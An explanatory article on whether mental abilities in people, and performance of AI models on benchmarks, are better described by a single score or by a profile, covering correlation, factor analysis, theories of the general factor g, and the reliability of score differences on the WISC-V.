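# Ability profiles instead of a single intelligence score, in people and in AI systems

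## Scores, profiles and correlations

Psychologists can rate a person's mental abilities with a single number, such as an IQ, or with an ability profile, which lists a separate score for each of several abilities. Researchers who evaluate AI systems can likewise publish a single index or report separate scores for mathematics, coding, memory and so on. A composite score combines the scores in a profile into one number.

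Take two people who sit the same four tests, each with an average score of 100.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mental rotation | Visual memory | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person A | 130 | 115 | 85 | 70 | 400 |
| Person B | 70 | 85 | 115 | 130 | 400 |

A and B both average exactly 100, the same as someone who is ordinary in all four skills, though neither of them is. Anybody hiring a proofreader would want A but couldn't tell that from the averages. How much this matters in general depends on how common people like A and B are, which depends on how strongly the four skills are correlated.

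### Putting different tests on one scale

The *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) defines a test as a systematic sample of someone's behaviour in some domain, scored by a standardized process. The raw score is often the number of correct answers. Raw scores make a poor profile because 30 out of 40 on an easy vocabulary test may be no better a performance than 12 out of 40 on a hard rotation test. Maryland Public Schools' *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* points out that the problem arises even between two versions of the same test, since one version can have harder questions.

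The usual remedy is the standard score, or z score, which is the person's raw score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from the mean. If the mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 5, a raw score of 30 becomes z = +2. The Wechsler intelligence tests convert z scores to a more convenient scale. Macmillan's *Converting Scores for Purposes of Comparison*, a textbook appendix, gives the rule as IQ = 100 + 15z, with a separate calculation for each age group. Person A's 130 in vocabulary is therefore two standard deviations above the mean, and the 70 in visual memory is two below.

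Standing can also be expressed as a percentile, the percentage of the comparison group that scored lower. If scores follow the bell curve, someone at the 84th percentile has a standard score of 115. Equal differences in standard score do not correspond to equal differences in percentile. Going from 100 to 115 takes a person past 34% of the group, but going from 115 to 130 takes them past only 14%. A profile in percentiles therefore exaggerates differences near the middle and shrinks them at the extremes.

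Standard scores and percentiles depend on a reference population, the group whose results set the scale. A ten-year-old who scores 130 relative to other ten-year-olds would get a different score for the same performance relative to adults. Likewise, an AI model's percentile among AI models may differ from its percentile among human test-takers.

Once the scores share a scale, a composite is a weighted sum, in which each score is multiplied by a weight and the products are added. With equal weights, A and B tie. If vocabulary gets double weight, the weighted averages are 106 for A and 94 for B. Their test scores are the same in both cases, so their order depends on the weights someone chose.

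### Correlation

The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to +1. With standard scores, r is the average across everyone of the product of each person's two z scores. People who are above the mean on both tests, or below it on both, raise the average. Person A, at +2 in vocabulary and −2 in visual memory, contributes −4.

The coefficient also gives the best straight-line guess at one score from another, since the expected z on the second test is r times the z on the first. If someone scores 130 on one test, the best guess for the second is 109 if the tests correlate at 0.3, and 122 if they correlate at 0.73. The typical error is about 14 points at r = 0.3 and about 10 at r = 0.73, compared with 15 for a guess made knowing nothing about the person. A correlation of 0.3 can be real and important across thousands of people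 but nearly useless for guessing one person's second score from the first.

### Factors and loadings

Ten tests yield 45 correlations, too many to take in by eye. Factor analysis describes them with fewer derived variables, called factors. The analyst infers these factors, which can't be observed directly, from the pattern of correlations, much as one might infer from a set of school marks that some pupils had been ill a lot that year.

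A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly its scores depend on that factor. With a single factor, the loading is the correlation between the test's scores and the factor. If that factor accounts for everything two tests have in common, the correlation between the tests equals the product of their loadings.

In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (2020), Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues gave nine tasks to 101 young adults and grouped the tasks into three abilities. The loadings on the general factor were 1.00 for working memory (holding and updating information in the mind), 0.54 for episodic memory (recalling lists or positions just seen) and 0.27 for perceptual speed (comparing two strings or shapes quickly). The implied correlation between episodic memory and perceptual speed is 0.54 × 0.27, or about 0.15.

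Squaring a loading gives the share of variance that the factor accounts for. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is the standard measure of how much people differ. In this sample the general factor accounts for 29% of the variance in episodic memory and 7% of the variance in perceptual speed. A person's standing on the factor would therefore be some guide to their episodic memory but almost none to their perceptual speed.

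The first principal component is similar to the factor. It is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the total variance in the battery. The factor covers only what the tests share, whereas the component also includes some of what is specific to each test. The two are nearly identical when correlations between the tests are high, but differ more as the correlations fall.

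### How much one number can carry

If every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, the first principal component weights all the tests equally, as *A Geometric Perspective on the Power of Principal Component Association Tests* (2017) sets out. The component is then in effect the plain average of the tests.

The share of variance it captures follows in a few lines. Put every test in standard scores, so that each has a variance of 1 and the battery as a whole has a variance of k. The variance of the sum of the scores is k (one unit from each test) plus k(k − 1)r (one r for each test paired with each other test). A component's squared weights have to add up to 1, which means dividing that variance by k and leaves 1 + (k − 1)r. The share is this figure divided by the battery's total, the general rule that *Graph of Graphs* (2023) also uses:

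share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The correlation between the composite and each single test is the square root of the share. For ten tests, the formula gives the values below. The last column is in IQ-style units and is calculated on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve.

| Correlation between every pair | Share of variance in the first component | Correlation of each test with the composite | Average gap between a person's best and worst test |
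| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 0.32 | 46 points |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.44 | 44 points |
| 0.3 | 37% | 0.61 | 39 points |
| 0.73 | 76% | 0.87 | 24 points |

In the top row, ten unrelated tests still produce a "first component" with 10% of the variance, because each test is a tenth of the battery. The 19% in the second row, at r = 0.1, is therefore less impressive than it looks. As the battery grows, the share falls towards r itself. Real correlations are never all equal, but using their average as r in the formula gives a minimum for the first component's share.

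At r = 0.73, a composite captures most of the variance in the tests. It correlates at 0.87 with every test, and the other nine dimensions hold under 3% of the variance each. At r = 0.1, it correlates at only 0.44 with each test, so discarding the profile discards most of what the tests measured. The result at r = 0.3 can be used to support either a single score or a profile, because the first component carries over five times as much variance as any other dimension, but 63% of the variance still lies outside it.

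The case for a profile depends on how weakly the skills correlate, which has to be measured because the names of the skills are a bad guide. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, examined MMLU-Pro, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models) with questions in 14 subjects from biology to economics. Across the models they analysed, scores in different subjects correlated at 0.95 on average, so the 14 scores gave little more information than one score would.

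The value of 0.73 was also measured. It is the median rank correlation between pairs of AI benchmarks on *benchmark correlations*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI. A rank correlation uses the models' places in the ranking instead of their scores. Some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations behind the median are rough.

### A correlation describes a population

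A correlation describes a group of test-takers, and individuals can differ widely from the group pattern. If scores follow a bell curve and two tests correlate at 0.3, about one person in eleven has a gap of 30 points or more between them. At 0.73, it is about one in 150. Person A's gap of 60 points between vocabulary and visual memory is much rarer. At a correlation of 0.3, roughly one person in 1,400 would have a gap that large in either direction, or some 36,000 people in a country of 50 million. The correlation is calculated with these people included, so it is consistent with a profile like Person A's.

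A correlation across people also doesn't show how two measures are related within one person. *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* uses speed and accuracy as an example. Faster people are often more accurate, but a person who tries to go faster makes more mistakes. *Ergodic Subspace Analysis* offers a general explanation for such reversals, which is that two kinds of performance may draw on the same resource. People with more of that resource do better at both, but a person who uses more of it on one has less left for the other.

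Schmiedek and colleagues looked for this kind of divergence in mental abilities. Their 101 adults repeated the nine tasks on about 100 days over roughly six months, so the team could calculate separate correlations for each person. These showed whether someone who did better than usual at one task on a given day also did better than usual at the others. The correlations varied a good deal from person to person, and they differed from the pattern across people. After the team removed longer-term trends such as gains from practice, the average loading of perceptual speed on the general factor was −0.06 within people, compared with 0.27 across people. For episodic memory, the average loading was 0.82 within people and the loading across people was 0.54. Noisier daily scores would not obviously lower one loading and raise the other. For almost all of the tasks, the correlations across people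 predicted a person's daily ups and downs no better than that person's own average did.

The result concerns fluctuations around a person's usual level, and two-thirds of the participants were university students. It undermines the common inference that, because these abilities correlate across people, one thing drives all of them in a given person. It doesn't challenge the general factor as a description of how people differ.

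The correlation between two tests also depends on who takes them. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.73 among all applicants to a college, and the admitted students' scores on the first test have only half the original spread. The correlation among those students drops to about 0.47, though nobody's abilities have changed. NCME calls this effect restriction of range.

Correlations between AI benchmarks depend heavily on the range of models tested. Epoch AI notes that one of its measures covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will fall in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations. Another benchmark in the collection covers only models released since December 2024, and two benchmarks may well rank models from such a short period differently. Some of the 0.73 correlation therefore reflects which models people chose to test.

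In an extreme case, the correlation between two benchmarks can change sign depending on which models are included. Sha and Zhao compared scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories, using a public leaderboard of AI models run by the company Hugging Face. The correlation was about +0.5 across all 4,576 models, but −0.64 in a subset of 188 that over-represented well-known models.

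Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes. Size cannot fully explain it, because controlling for size barely changed the correlation inside the subset (to −0.625), and they suggest that selection or styles of training also contributed. The negative correlation makes a composite score a poor guide for choosing among those 188 models. Sha and Zhao prove that no composite with positive weights can correlate above 0.42 with both benchmarks at once, which is the two-test case of the square root in the table above. The contrast between the two skills accounts for 82% of the variance among these models, and a total score cancels it out.

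Psychologists have argued for about a century over a milder version of the same effect in people. Charles Spearman, the British psychologist who first proposed a general factor, suggested in 1927 that mental tests correlate less among abler people. If so, a single score would describe the ablest test-takers worst. In *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, Blum and Holling (2017) found 408 studies relevant to how the correlations vary with ability or age. In *Spearman's law of diminishing returns in normative samples*, Saklofske, Yang and colleagues describe the published results as mixed, but cite a 2004 review that found evidence of a difference by ability level.

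## The general factor in human test scores

Scores on almost any two mental tests correlate positively across a population, a finding that psychologists call the positive manifold. People who know more words than average also tend to be better at arithmetic, rotating shapes in their heads and remembering lists. The finding has held up for more than a century, and psychologists have argued all that time about what causes it and whether to describe it with one factor or several.

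### Spearman's 1904 study

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) examined whether simple laboratory tests of the senses were related to intelligence in ordinary life. He tested 123 people, including children at a village school in Berkshire and boys at a preparatory school for Harrow. They judged which of two tones was higher, which of two cards was darker or which of two weights was heavier. He used examination results and teachers' impressions as measures of intelligence. He also asked the oldest pupil at the village school which of her schoolmates had the most common sense.

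His best-known table covers 22 boys at the preparatory school, all of whom were taking music lessons. He adjusted their school ranks for age.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

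All 15 correlations are positive, and they average 0.61. Spearman was more impressed by their order, which he called a hierarchy. The numbers nearly always fall from left to right and top to bottom, so the subjects keep roughly the same ranking whichever one you compare them with.

A single common factor would produce this pattern, because the correlation between two tests would then be the product of their loadings on that factor. If classics depends on the factor more than English does, it should correlate more strongly than English with each of the other four subjects, and by the same ratio. The observed ratio is 1.24 for French, 1.09 for mathematics, 1.22 for pitch and 1.24 for music. Loadings of 0.96, 0.88, 0.80, 0.75, 0.67 and 0.65, in the order of the table, reproduce all 15 correlations to within about 0.06.

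Spearman also wanted to show that the sensory tests and the ratings of intelligence shared the same factor. Measurement errors weaken correlations, so he corrected for these errors. In the village school, the sensory tests correlated with the ratings at 0.38 on average, with each other at 0.25, and the ratings correlated with each other at 0.55. He divided 0.38 by √(0.25 × 0.55), which gives about 1.02. A true correlation can't exceed 1, but errors in the three inputs can push the estimate above 1. Other calculations gave slightly lower values, and Spearman settled on 1.00. He concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", which psychologists now call the general factor, or g.

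The evidence was much weaker than Spearman believed. With 22 boys, an observed correlation of 0.66 is compatible with a true value from about 0.33 to 0.85. Larger studies had also found much weaker correlations. He calculated a correlation of only 0.19 between reaction time and teachers' ratings from data on some 1,100 American children, and tests at Columbia University had an average correlation of 0.06 with students' grades. He attributed these low figures to poor testing conditions and, at Columbia, also to a narrow range of ability. His criticism of the conditions at Columbia was reasonable, since each student took 22 tests in 45 minutes while the examiner also recorded the shape of their nose and ears.

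Spearman's own data also contained an exception to the single factor. Two Latin exercises had more in common with each other than one factor could explain, and so did two French exercises. After correction, what the Latin exercises had in common correlated at only 0.86 with what the French exercises had in common. The next dispute was about intermediate factors like these, which cover some tests but not all.

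### From primary abilities to a hierarchy

In *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938), the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone analysed 56 tests taken by about 240 students and reported no general factor. He described seven primary abilities instead: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, memory, perceptual speed and reasoning.

Much of his disagreement with Spearman came from a choice that factor analysis leaves to the analyst. Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.6, two spatial tests correlate at 0.6, and each verbal test correlates at 0.3 with each spatial test. Two quite different descriptions fit these numbers exactly.

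| Description | Loadings | Correlation within a pair | Correlation between pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General factor, plus a verbal and a spatial factor | 0.55 on the general factor, 0.55 on the test's own group factor | 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Verbal and spatial abilities that correlate at 0.5 | 0.77 on the test's own ability | 0.60 | 0.77 × 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.30 |

Thurstone preferred descriptions in which each test depends on as few factors as possible, so he did not include a factor common to all of them. But if the primary abilities correlate, an analyst can factor those correlations too. In the example, a general factor on which both abilities load at 0.71 accounts for their correlation of 0.5. Each test's indirect loading on the general factor is then 0.77 × 0.71, or 0.55, the same as in the first description. Spearman reanalysed Thurstone's data in 1939 and found a general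 factor. Thurstone later let his primary abilities correlate and accepted a general factor above them.

The American psychologist John Carroll supported this hierarchy with much broader evidence in *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), where he reanalysed more than 460 data sets using a single method. He arranged abilities in three levels, with dozens of narrow abilities (such as speed at rotating simple shapes) at the bottom, eight broad abilities in the middle and g at the top.

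Raymond Cattell and his student John Horn had reached a similar list of broad abilities through separate research. Cattell began with fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallized intelligence, which is knowledge and skill acquired through experience. Horn added other abilities but rejected g. In the late 1990s, the test developer Kevin McGrew combined their work with Carroll's into what is now called Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Most modern intelligence tests draw on it.

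| Broad ability | Usual symbol | Example of a task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluid reasoning | Gf | Find the missing piece in an unfamiliar pattern |
| Comprehension-knowledge (crystallized intelligence) | Gc | Define words |
| Working memory | Gwm | Repeat a list of digits backwards |
| Visual processing | Gv | Recognise a shape after rotation |
| Auditory processing | Ga | Blend separate speech sounds into a word |
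| Processing speed | Gs | Mark matching symbols against the clock |
| Long-term storage and retrieval | Glr | Learn pairs of words and recall them later |

Recent versions split long-term storage from retrieval. They also include quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and several abilities that standard batteries seldom test.

### How much of the variance g accounts for

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first principal component of a battery of human tests typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. In a ten-test battery where all the correlations equal r, that share would correspond to an r between 0.33 and 0.56. The general factor, which leaves out what is specific to each test, would account for 33–56% of the variance, because its share in this case is r. The typical test therefore depends about as much on other things as on g. Human batteries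 fall between the cases of r = 0.3 and r = 0.73 in the previous section.

The broad abilities correlate with one another at about 0.6 on average. This is higher than the average correlation between single tests because each broad ability combines several tests, so the errors and peculiarities of any one test matter less.

The general factor also changes little from one large test battery to another. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) report that the general factors from three batteries given to the same people were completely correlated. This is strong evidence that the composite is stable, as it must be to be useful as a measure of people. It is weaker evidence for a single cause, because any large and varied set of tests will average out the same specific skills.

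### Disputes over the broad abilities

Psychologists agree much less about the middle of the hierarchy. Johnson and Bouchard rejected the division into fluid and crystallized intelligence and proposed verbal, perceptual and image-rotation abilities instead. They also noted evidence that fluid reasoning and g are largely the same, which leaves little reason to list fluid reasoning as a separate broad ability.

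Canivez and Youngstrom (2019), in *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory*, object to merging the Cattell-Horn theory with Carroll's. Horn thought g was a statistical artefact, whereas Carroll thought it was real, so he usually assigned everything the tests share to g first and only what remained to the broad abilities. When independent researchers apply this procedure to modern batteries, they tend to find a large general factor and rather little variance for the broad abilities. Canivez and Youngstrom conclude that psychologists should be wary of basing decisions about a client on separate broad-ability scores.

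If broad abilities correlate at 0.6 and g accounts for all of that correlation, then g explains 60% of the variance in each ability, and the other 40% is distinct from g. Clinicians estimate each ability from a score on two or three short tests, and that score also contains measurement error. The part of the score that is both reliable and distinct from g may therefore be quite small.

McGill and Dombrowski (2019) make a related complaint about test publishers, who have offered users more and more scores based on CHC theory while a growing number of independent studies have cast doubt on whether many of the tests fit the theory.

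McGrew and his colleagues answered the statistical criticism in *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (2023). They argue that assigning the variance shared among tests to g first biases the result in g's favour. They instead used a network model, which links tests directly without assuming a hidden factor behind them. In data from people aged 9 to 19 who had taken the Woodcock-Johnson battery, the tests grouped largely as CHC theory predicts.

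This is a fair reply to the claim that the broad abilities barely exist, because the variance left for them depends on the order in which an analyst assigns it. But the Woodcock-Johnson is a poor choice for an independent test because its developers, including McGrew, designed it around CHC theory. A clinician also can't use the network result to judge how reliably one child's visual-processing score differs from that child's total, which was Canivez and Youngstrom's concern.

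In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023), McGrew conceded that the work of Cattell, Horn and Carroll is better treated as a family of related theories than as a single merged theory, CHC. For practical purposes, CHC is best regarded as a good catalogue of what tests measure. It doesn't explain why the abilities exist or why they correlate.

### Gardner's separate intelligences

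The American psychologist Howard Gardner went further than Thurstone or Horn, proposing in *Frames of Mind* (1983) that people have several largely independent intelligences. His list now has eight: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinesthetic, interpersonal, intrapersonal and naturalistic (skill at recognising and classifying living things). Gardner relied mainly on evidence from brain injuries, child development, prodigies and savants, and much less on correlations between tests.

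If Gardner's eight intelligences are independent, tests of them should correlate at around zero. Visser gave 200 people two tests for each intelligence, along with a test of general ability and a personality inventory, and published the results in *Beyond g* with Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon in 2006. The tests yielded a large general factor (g). Linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests loaded substantially on it, while musical, bodily-kinesthetic and intrapersonal tests had lower loadings. According to *The g Factor vs Gardner's Multiple Intelligences*, an article from RIOT IQ, a company that sells an IQ test, each domain was a blend of g and other influences.

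The result contradicts Gardner's claim of independence for the five domains with substantial loadings, but it is much more consistent with that claim for the other three. Someone's score on a general intelligence test is a poor guide to their sense of rhythm or their coordination, though whether to call those abilities "intelligences" is largely a question of definition.

Gardner had long known that nearly every test of ability correlates "at least a little bit" with others, as he grants in a passage quoted by RIOT IQ's *Are there multiple intelligences in the human mind*. But he does not accept the correlations at face value, because he thinks most tests require linguistic and logical skill whatever else they are meant to measure. A person who reads instructions quickly and reasons well about the questions could then do well on a "spatial" test without much spatial ability. In his 2006 reply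 to Visser and her co-authors, *On Failing to Grasp the Core of MI Theory*, he likewise objected that their tests did not properly capture the intelligences he had proposed.

The objection is reasonable in principle, since shared test demands do inflate correlations. It is weaker against this study because Visser included nonverbal measures in most of the domains. It would be more persuasive if Gardner's supporters could identify a set of tests that met his standards and showed near-zero correlations. Some researchers have found several factors using practical tasks built around his categories, but separate factors can still correlate, as Thurstone's did.

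### Four explanations of the positive manifold

Spearman proposed a common cause, a general capacity that varies between people and that every mental task uses to varying degrees. In his account, a person's score on a test is the test's loading times the person's level of that capacity, plus something specific to the test. He later called the capacity "mental energy". Krakauer lists more recent candidates, including the speed or efficiency of neural processing and a network of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes. Kovacs and Conway (2019) note that there is no consensus on any psychological or neural basis for a general ability.

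The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the correlations between test scores don't require a general factor. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916), he used dice to represent small, unrelated elements of the mind, with each test drawing on many of them.

Four dice are enough to show the idea. Each person rolls all four, and each test adds up three of them.

| Test | Dice it adds up | Score for someone who rolls 6, 1, 5, 2 |
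| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2nd, 3rd, 4th | 8 |
| B | 1st, 3rd, 4th | 13 |
| C | 1st, 2nd, 4th | 9 |
| D | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 12 |

The dice are independent, and no die counts toward all four tests. But any two tests share two of their three dice, so across many people every pair of tests correlates at 2/3. A factor analyst who saw only the scores would find a general factor that fits the correlations perfectly, with a loading of 0.82 for every test. The first principal component would account for 75% of the variance.

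Thomson's elements can also reproduce Spearman's hierarchy. Suppose there are thousands of elements and each test draws on a random selection of them. If one test uses 64% of the pool and another uses 25%, their expected correlation is √(0.64 × 0.25), or 0.4. Two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 on a single factor would have the same correlation, because 0.8 × 0.5 is also 0.4. Tests with higher loadings would be the ones that use more elements.

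*A Gaggle of g's*, a history of the dispute, argues that Thomson's mature theory amounts to a restatement of Spearman's. The dice example partly supports this view. A person's scores on the four tests add up to three times the total of their dice, and a follower of Spearman could call that total g. But the two accounts still predict different effects from a change. Raising a common cause would improve every test, whereas raising the first die would improve B, C and D but not A.

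In the mutualism model, the abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because they help one another grow. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, adapted equations that ecologists use for species that benefit each other. A larger vocabulary makes reading easier, for example, and reading adds to vocabulary. For one ability, x₁, the equation is:

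growth of x₁ = a·x₁·(1 − x₁/K₁) + a·x₁·(M₁₂x₂ + M₁₃x₃ + …)/K₁

Here a is a growth rate, K₁ is the limit the ability would reach on its own, and each M measures how much another ability helps it grow. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + M₁₂x₂ + M₁₃x₃ + …, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others.

In an example with four abilities, the limits vary independently from person to person and every M is 0.2. Solving the four equations together shows that each adult ability is proportional to 1.5 times its own limit plus 0.5 times each of the other three limits. Any two abilities then correlate at 0.67, as in the dice example, although there was no general ability at the start.

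Mutualism predicts that people who are ahead in one ability will make faster progress in others, which a correlation table for adults can't test. Some evidence fits this prediction. Among adolescents and young adults who took the same tests twice, about a year and a half apart, those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. But good schooling or some other shared influence might produce the same pattern. Mutualism also doesn't easily explain why people in training studies who practise a skill such as working memory usually show little improvement in unrelated abilities.

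Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, start from the same premise as Thomson but specify what the tests sample. Some are general processes that control attention, such as holding a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction. Others are specific to verbal, spatial or other material. As Burgoyne and colleagues (2022) explain, all tests correlate because they draw on the same pool of general processes. Tests of the same kind cluster into broad abilities because they also share specific processes.

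In process overlap theory, strength in one kind of process can't make up for weakness in the other. Suppose someone's attention is good enough for half the problems on a test and their verbal skill is good enough for 90%. If the two are independent, the person solves 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. They would also solve 45% of the problems on a spatial test if their spatial skill were just as good. Weak attention lowers both scores, so neither shows how good the person's verbal or spatial skill is. This would explain why correlations between tests might be higher among less able people, as Spearman suggested in 1927. It would also explain why fluid reasoning is so close to g, since tests of fluid reasoning depend most on attention.

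Linda Gottfredson, a prominent defender of g, replied in *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016). Her challenge is fair, because if a handful of attention processes enter into every mental test, they look much like the "group of functions" that Spearman had allowed for in 1904. The two sides still disagree about whether those processes form a single capacity. In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) argue that there are several capacities, and that g results from the way tests sample them.

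### Why factor analysis can't choose between them

Every pair of tests correlates at 0.67 under three different models, which are a common cause with loadings of 0.82, Thomson's dice, and four abilities that strengthen each other. Factor analysis uses only the correlations, so it finds the same general factor in all three cases. A larger sample would not distinguish the models, because it would only measure the 0.67 more precisely.

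This also holds beyond small examples. *Measuring mental capacity* develops a modern version of Thomson's model and describes it as statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's, even though the two imply radically different views of how the brain works. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, a statistician's notes on the question, considers whether the detailed scatter of individual scores might distinguish the two models, but both include random noise, so neither makes the sharp geometric prediction that such a test would need.

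Better evidence has to come from something other than correlations between test scores. Researchers can follow children over time, train one ability and look for gains in others, or study what happens to the rest of a person's abilities after an injury to one part of the brain. So far this work has not clearly favored one explanation, and more than one could be true. For example, a child could have generally efficient neurons and also build vocabulary by reading.

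The choice among these accounts affects what an IQ score means. If a common cause exists, an IQ of 130 estimates how much of it a person has. Kovacs and Conway would instead treat the score as an index that summarizes several specific abilities, as a consumer price index summarizes many prices. The score would predict school marks or job performance equally well under any of the accounts, since its correlations with those outcomes would be unchanged.

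## What a profile adds to a person's total score

The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, now in its fifth edition (WISC-V), gives a child a full-scale IQ and five index scores. Each index score combines two short tests, called subtests, of one broad ability. The *WISC-V Score Report*, a sample of the document a psychologist works from, contains this profile:

| | Score | Standard error of measurement |
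| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal comprehension | 106 | 4.74 |
| Visual spatial | 111 | 4.24 |
| Fluid reasoning | 94 | 3.67 |
| Working memory | 82 | 4.24 |
| Processing speed | 95 | 5.61 |
| Full-scale IQ | 97 | 3.00 |

The standard error of measurement is how much a score would typically vary if the same child could take the test many times without learning from it. The full-scale IQ of 97 is close to average, but the index scores range from 82 to 111. The profile adds something only if some of those gaps are real and predict something.

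### Reliable gaps and unusual gaps

A gap between two scores is reliable if measurement error alone would rarely produce one as large. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two scores' squared standard errors. The usual threshold is 1.96 times that standard error, which error alone would exceed only 5% of the time. For verbal comprehension and fluid reasoning the threshold is 11.75 points, so this child's 12-point gap is just large enough to be reliable. The 11-point gap between verbal comprehension and processing speed is below its threshold, which is higher, at 14.4 points, because the processing-speed score is less precise.

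A reliable gap between two index scores is not necessarily unusual. A 12-point gap is reliable, but if the two scores correlate at 0.6, roughly the average for broad abilities, about 37% of children will have a gap at least that large in one direction or the other.

The psychologist A. B. Silverstein made the same point about an earlier Wechsler test. By Silverstein's figures, 49% of all test-takers would have a gap of at least 9 points between two scores, 35% at least 12 and 20% at least 16. Gaps of that size were reliable, but Silverstein thought them hardly abnormal. The manual for the third edition of the children's test printed one table showing the gap needed for statistical significance and another showing how often each gap occurred in the norming sample, which serves as the reference population.

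Frequencies for a single pair of scores still make profiles look more unusual than they are, because a psychologist who has five index scores can compare ten pairs. The sample child's largest gap is 29 points, between visual spatial and working memory. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.6, only 3% of children would have a gap that large between those two abilities, but about 19% would have one between their best and worst scores, whichever those were. The average gap between best and worst would be 22 points, and nine children in ten would have at least one pair of scores 12 or more points apart, so a flat profile would be unusual.

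Low scores are common for the same reason. Researchers counted them among the 2,200 children aged 6 to 16 in the US norming sample for the fourth edition, which has four index scores instead of five. They set the cut-off at the 9th percentile, an index score of about 80. They described a child's results as uncommon only when six or more of the ten subtests, or two or more of the index scores, fell that low. Children of below-average intelligence were 75 times more likely than those of above-average intelligence to have at least one impaired subtest score.

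### The reliability of a difference

The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between people rather than measurement error. *The effect of processing speed on academic fluency in children* gives high reliabilities, from 0.88 to 0.93, for the WISC-V index scores. However, the difference between two such scores can be much less reliable than either score.

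Put both tests in standard scores, so that each has a variance of 1. Call their reliabilities R₁ and R₂ and their correlation r.

1. The variance of the difference between the scores is 1 + 1 − 2r, or 2(1 − r).
2. The errors in the two tests are independent, so their variances add up even though the scores are subtracted. The error variance of the difference is (1 − R₁) + (1 − R₂).
3. The remaining variance is real. It equals R₁ + R₂ − 2r.

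Dividing the real variance by the total, and then both by 2, gives the reliability of the difference:

reliability of the difference = (mean reliability of the two tests − r) / (1 − r)

For two tests that each have a reliability of 0.90, the formula gives the following values. The last two columns are standard deviations in IQ-style points.

| Correlation between the tests | Reliability of the difference | Spread of real gaps | Spread due to error |
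| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 16.4 | 6.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 11.6 | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 6.7 |

Subtracting one test score from another removes what the two tests share but keeps the measurement error from both. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8, half of the variation in the gap between a person's two scores is error. When those scores differ by 20 points, the best estimate of the real gap is therefore 10. If the same tests correlated at 0.9, all of the variation in the gap would be error.

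Strongly correlated tests therefore make a good total but a poor profile. Making the tests much longer would help. If two tests correlate at 0.8, each would need a reliability of 0.97 for the difference between their scores to be about as reliable as it is at a correlation of 0.3. Under the standard formula for lengthening a test, each would have to be about three and a half times as long.

### The dispute over subtest profiles

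Many clinicians have gone beyond comparing index scores and used subtest analysis, in which they compare each subtest score with the child's own average and interpret the high and low scores, for example as signs of a learning disorder. Subtest scores are less reliable than index scores because subtests are shorter. Subtracting the child's average also removes much of the general factor, which is what a battery measures best.

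In 1990, Paul McDermott, John Fantuzzo and Joseph Glutting urged psychologists to "just say no" to subtest analysis and interpret only the full-scale IQ. *Wechsler's Intelligence Scales*, an article in the same journal volume, similarly concluded that the tests were most valid as measures of overall IQ and least valid when clinicians interpreted profiles or single subtests.

Marley Watkins, Gary Canivez and others have continued this criticism, and some of the most damaging evidence comes from retesting. When 225 children and adolescents from an outpatient neuropsychology clinic took the WISC-V twice, on average 2.6 years apart, their full-scale IQs were fairly stable, with a correlation above 0.80. The average correlation was 0.66 for single subtests, 0.36 for differences between a child's composite scores, such as the indexes, and 0.26 for differences between a child's subtest scores. Unusual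 gaps between scores at the first testing seldom reappeared at the second.

The formula for difference scores predicts a similar result. If subtests with a stability of 0.66 correlate with one another at 0.5, the differences between them should have a stability of about 0.32. Some of the instability could be real change, since 2.6 years is a long time in childhood, but that doesn't much help a clinician who wants to plan several years of schooling around a profile.

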